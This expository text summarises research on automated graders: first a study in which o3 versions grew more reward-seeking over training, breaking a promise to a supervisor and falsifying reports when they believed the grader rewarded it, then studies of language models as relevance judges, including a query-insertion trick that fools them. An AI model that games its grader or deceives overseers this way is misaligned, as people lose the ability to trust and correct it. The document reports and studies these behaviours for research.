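Besides being shaped by the score, a capable model may form beliefs about how its graders work and act on those beliefs. A grader here is any automated process that scores the model's output, such as a reward model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this possibility on versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning.

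A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader agree. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and papers in which they disagree, and trained two copies of each model version on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish only by using it.

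| Stage of training | Breaks the promise: grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader rewards, and it made little difference that leadership wanted the opposite. A second task, about falsifying reports, produced similar results.

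A repeat of the experiment used matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where honesty plays no part. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to follow the grader instead of users, leadership or a fictional EU law grew during training. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better. The increase in following the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

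To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and leadership. The method usually identified whom each copy had been trained to please, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned toward the grader before this training.

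These versions of o3 learned mainly from tasks that a program can grade, such as code that must pass tests, so the experiment does not show that a chatbot trained on human comparisons would do the same. If one did, the origin of a reward model's preferences would matter even more. A chatbot that had inferred that its reward model scores lists highly would write them even for a user who had asked for a paragraph, whether most labelers, a few, or none had preferred lists.

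## Language models as judges: agreement with each other and with people

Language models now supply many of the labels that people used to give. They judge documents for search researchers and compare replies for developers who train reward models. They are cheap to use. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) report paying $2.63 to have Llama 3 70B label about 4,200 passages, and $29.49 for GPT-4. Different models often give the same labels, but a bias that several models share raises their agreement, just as a shared mistake does among people.

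In *Large Language Model Relevance Assessors Agree with One Another More than with Human Assessors* (2025), Fröbe and colleagues report the finding stated in the title. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues warn in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) that such agreement may reflect a biased idea of relevance, although their own results show no clear gap between models' agreement with one another and with people. When four models judged passages for short queries from two TREC collections, the Fleiss' kappas among them were 0.39 and 0.43. One of the four, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had Cohen's kappas of 0.41 and 0.39 with the official labels, though the two kinds of kappa are not strictly comparable.

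### When a model and an assessor disagree

In 2024, TREC ran a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems answer questions in sentences that cite web passages. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had GPT-4o and NIST's assessors judge whether each cited passage gave its sentence full, partial or no support. Both judged about 10,900 pairs of sentences and passages, from 45 systems and 36 topics.

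On 22 topics, the assessors did not see GPT-4o's labels and agreed with them on 56% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o gave the more generous label on 31% of these pairs, and the assessor did on 13%. On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement was 72%. Seeing the labels may have helped the assessors catch mistakes, or the assessors may have deferred to GPT-4o.

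One answer stated that Taylor Swift became less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited article quotes a source who calls her "way less naive" after a breakup. The assessor labeled this "no support" and GPT-4o labeled it "partial support". GPT-4o's label seems right, since the passage supports part of the sentence.

Thakur and colleagues then took 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, and gave them to another person and to a second model, Llama 3.1 405B. These are the kappas:

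| New judge | Assessor unaided: with GPT-4o | Assessor unaided: with assessor | Assessor saw GPT-4o's label: with GPT-4o | Assessor saw GPT-4o's label: with assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.46 | −0.06 |

The independent person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor. The difference comes entirely from disputed pairs, those on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, because on the other pairs a third judge matches both or neither. On the unaided topics, this person matched GPT-4o on 51% of the disputed pairs and the assessor on 31%. Disputed pairs made up 44% of the total, so this 20-point difference shrinks to roughly 9 points over all pairs. On the topics where assessors saw GPT-4o's labels, the difference over all pairs was about 4 points.

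Leniency may explain some of this result. The independent person chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs, while the assessors chose "no support" for 47%, so the person was bound to match the more generous labels more often. But Thakur and colleagues also found clear mistakes by the assessors, who sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating security specialists as police.

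Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, had five language models grade two-minute podcast segments that TREC assessors had already graded. The models' majority and the assessor chose opposite ends of the scale for 826 query-segment pairs. Three independent experts in search research graded 22 of these pairs, drawn at random. The experts agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 to 0.82) and with the models (0.71 to 0.86), but strongly disagreed with the assessors (−0.55 to −0.77).

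One person's leniency does not easily explain this. Still, 22 extreme cases are weak evidence about the other 18,000 or so pairs. TREC's assessors could also listen to the audio and read the text around each segment, which may have justified some of their verdicts.

### System rankings from machine labels

Machine labels often rank systems much as human labels do, even when many individual labels differ. In the support study, the taus between GPT-4o's system rankings and those of the unaided assessors were 0.88 and 0.89 on two measures. The taus for individual answers were only 0.47 and 0.54, because single answers don't benefit from averaging.

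*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024) similarly found that labels from GPT-4o, using a published judging prompt called UMBRELA, could replace manual ones for ranking 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. Having people work with the model's help did not bring the rankings any closer to the fully manual ones. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 did about as well as GPT-4o with the same prompt and that smaller models did worse.

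The podcast collections show how this can fail. Tau between the five models' rankings of systems and the assessors' ranking was 0.79 to 0.85 for the 2020 collection and 0.41 to 0.62 for 2021. In 2021, the system that the assessors ranked first fell four to six places in the models' rankings. Segments that the assessor rejected but all five models placed in the top two grades made up 11.4% of judged pairs in 2021 and 2.5% in 2020. The opposite conflict was rare in both years.

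Mansour and colleagues suspect that the models favor systems that match keywords, because a standard keyword system rose from 18th to 9th place in 2021. But if the 2021 assessors made an unusual number of mistakes, some of these changes in rank may be corrections.

High correlations can also hide errors among the best systems. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024) found that machine labels ranked top systems unfairly and very often produced statistically significant differences that human labels did not support. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected 42 sets of machine labels for the same TREC data and found that many gave consistent rankings but stricter or more lenient scores.

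### Calibrated machine labels

The strongest evidence that machine labels can be better than official ones comes from Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. Their judge, a Qwen model, repeatedly compares ten documents at a time for one query, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. As with replies about necklaces and refried beans, scores for different queries have no common scale. The judge therefore also answers five yes/no questions about each document, from whether its topic is related to the query to whether it treats the subject in depth. The questions are the same for every query, so the answers can tie the scales together:

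chance of a yes = σ( sharpness × (stretch × score + shift − difficulty) ).

Each question has its own sharpness and difficulty, and each query has its own stretch and shift. The question of whether a document directly answers the query had a sharpness of 1.16 and a difficulty of 0.71. If a query has a stretch of 1 and a shift of −1, a document with a score of 2 has a 58% chance of a yes on this question. If the shift is −3 instead, the chance falls to 12%. The calibration never changes the order of documents within a query.

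To test the labels, 46 paid annotators graded 2,268 documents without seeing any existing labels. When annotators found one document useful and another not, the machine scores ranked the useful one higher 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the official labels. The official labels' figure is low partly because they are yes/no and tie on about half of these pairs, and each tie counts as half right. When the official labels do separate two documents, they are right about 80% of the time. Two search experts also compared sets of documents blind. On the 134 queries where the experts agreed, they preferred the machine's set to the official one 89.6% of the time.

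But most of these official labels came from benchmarks with sparse labels, not from assessors who had read a whole pool. The annotators' questions were also deliberately similar to the judge's five questions, which gives the machine judge an advantage. Cohere funded the study and sells two of the 14 rerankers (systems that reorder search results) that it compared. NIST's grades for two TREC collections provide an independent check. Under those grades, 51 pairs of rerankers differed significantly, and the same reranker scored higher under the machine labels in every pair.

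### The judge as a ceiling

Soboroff (2024), a NIST researcher who also worked on the support study, objects to the whole approach in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, arguing that judging and searching are the same problem because both predict which documents are relevant. If a model were the best available judge, it could serve as the search system. A judge gets a perfect score when measured against its own judgments, so a system that improves on the judge loses points for each of the judge's errors it corrects.

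Human answer keys have this ceiling too, as Soboroff acknowledges. What matters for the ranking is whether the judge and the systems make the same errors. Suppose a person and a model each mislabel 10% of documents, and the person's slips are unrelated to the systems' errors:

| System tested | True accuracy | Score from the person's labels | Score from the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 90% | 82% | 100% |
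| A model that corrects half of its errors | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| A perfect system | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The person's labels understate every system's accuracy but rank the systems correctly, while the model's labels reverse the ranking. This circularity is a practical danger because search systems increasingly contain the same language models that researchers use as judges. Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024) warn that a single judge can favor systems built on similar models, and propose combining several smaller models, which helps only if their biases differ. *Judging the Judges* describes how Clarke and Dietz deliberately exploited the circularity. They built search results using the same procedure that had produced TREC's machine labels, and the results scored consistently higher on those labels than on human ones.

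Schmidt and colleagues looked for such favoritism in the zerank rerankers, which were trained on the preferences of several language models, as reward models can be. On one group of benchmarks, two zerank models came last and second to last by the official labels but first and second by the machine labels. On the TREC collections, the newer model came first by the machine labels in both years, but 14th and 9th by NIST's grades. It did not trail the leader by a statistically significant margin under NIST's grades, and NIST had never judged 8.9% of the passages in the model's top ten results, so those passages counted as irrelevant.

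In 66 contests where the machine labels favored a zerank model and the official labels favored its rival, human annotators chose zerank 79% of the time. Zerank's similarity to the models that produced the machine labels therefore does not fully explain why those labels favored it, though they could still exaggerate the size of its lead.

Soboroff accepts that a machine judge can be useful if it has information that the systems it judges lack. One example is a classifier trained on one assessor's labels for the test topic. A model could also flag an assessor's possible mistakes, but this would need care because people tend to trust a computer's suggestions too readily.

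### Passages that repeat the query

Alaofi and colleagues found that many language models can mistake an irrelevant passage for a relevant one if it contains the search query. They generated passages of 100 random words, inserted a query at a random point and asked nine models to grade the result. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages as perfectly relevant. It was wrong more often when queries were inserted into real but irrelevant passages, though when wrong it usually gave only the lowest positive grade. GPT-4o rarely made this mistake on the random passages, so newer models may be less vulnerable.

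Few readers would defend those labels, so this is an artifact. Yet many of the larger models agreed with NIST's assessors about as well as human judges typically agree with one another. This is possible because an overall kappa gives little weight to a failure on one kind of passage. The models also marked too many passages as relevant in ordinary testing. NIST's assessors marked 33% of passages as relevant, while Cohere's Command-R+ marked 70% to 84%, depending on the prompt.

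A model trained on such labels could learn to reward repetition of the query. Alaofi and colleagues point out that matching words can also sway people, so human labels do not entirely remove the problem. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) groups query-document pairs by meaning and measures agreement within each group to find failures of this kind.

### Fuller descriptions of the request

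Some disagreement may arise because machine judges usually see only a short query. Keller and colleagues had language models write the kind of description and narrative that TREC topics traditionally include, then gave these to the judges. The results for gpt-oss-120b on two TREC collections were:

| What the judge received | 2019: kappa with official labels | 2019: average gap in grades | 2020: kappa with official labels | 2020: average gap in grades |
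|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Topic written from the query | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Topic written from the query, one relevant document and one irrelevant document | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

A topic written from the query alone made the judge's errors smaller but did not clearly increase exact agreement. Adding the two example documents increased it, but the examples contain information about the official assessor's interpretation, so some of the gain comes from that information rather than from a fuller description. On an older collection, kappa was 0.56 with topics written by people and 0.44 with the best machine-written topics.

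Complete topics also raised agreement among the four models, from 0.39 to 0.43 on the 2019 collection and from 0.43 to 0.49 on the 2020 one. The share of passages the models accepted fell from 71% to 60% on the first and from 63% to 51% on the second, but stayed above the assessors' 44% and 32%. Models can agree more without understanding the searcher better. If a language model writing the description guesses that someone asking about dysarthria has a sibling with cerebral palsy, every judge that reads the description will adopt that guess.

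Even when given only the query, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the 2019 collection's assessors at a kappa of 0.41, well above the 0.11 to 0.19 that Parry's academics had with the same assessors. But the academics mostly rejudged passages that the assessors had accepted, so they had fewer easy rejections to agree on. The official labels have also been public for years, and the model may have seen them in training.

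### Shared concept or shared habits

Models may agree because they have all learned what people mean by relevance, or because they trained on much of the same text and picked up the same biases. Suppose two models each match the searcher's own yes/no labels on 80% of documents. If their errors were independent, they would agree with each other on 68%. If they instead agree on 90%, both are wrong about the same 15% of documents, compared with 4% under independence. Some documents are hard for everyone, so one would also need to check how often two people are wrong about the same documents.

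The support study offers slight evidence that GPT-4o and Llama share judging habits. On the unaided topics, Llama's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, while the person's was 0.29. If GPT-4o had only been right more often than the assessors, a careful person should have agreed with it about as often as Llama did. Both models also chose "partial support" for about half of the disputed pairs. The person's own mistakes could account for part of the difference in kappa.

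Only the person who made a request can settle whether a judge understood it, because another outside judge may misread it too. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023), which describes work at Microsoft's search engine Bing, compared labels from language models and human labelers with labels from real searchers. The language models agreed with the searchers more than any group of human labelers did, and less-trained crowd workers agreed least. This is good evidence that models can learn the intended concept, although the researchers had chosen the model and its prompt to fit a sample of searchers' labels.

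To find out why models agree, researchers could collect labels from the searcher, several models and several other people, then look at the documents on which the models all agree with each other but not with the other people. The models' agreement reflects the concept if the searcher's labels for these documents usually match theirs, and a shared bias if the searcher's labels usually match the other people's. For preference labels, the user who wrote the prompt can take the searcher's place and choose between the two replies, as long as the labels are meant to capture what that user wanted.
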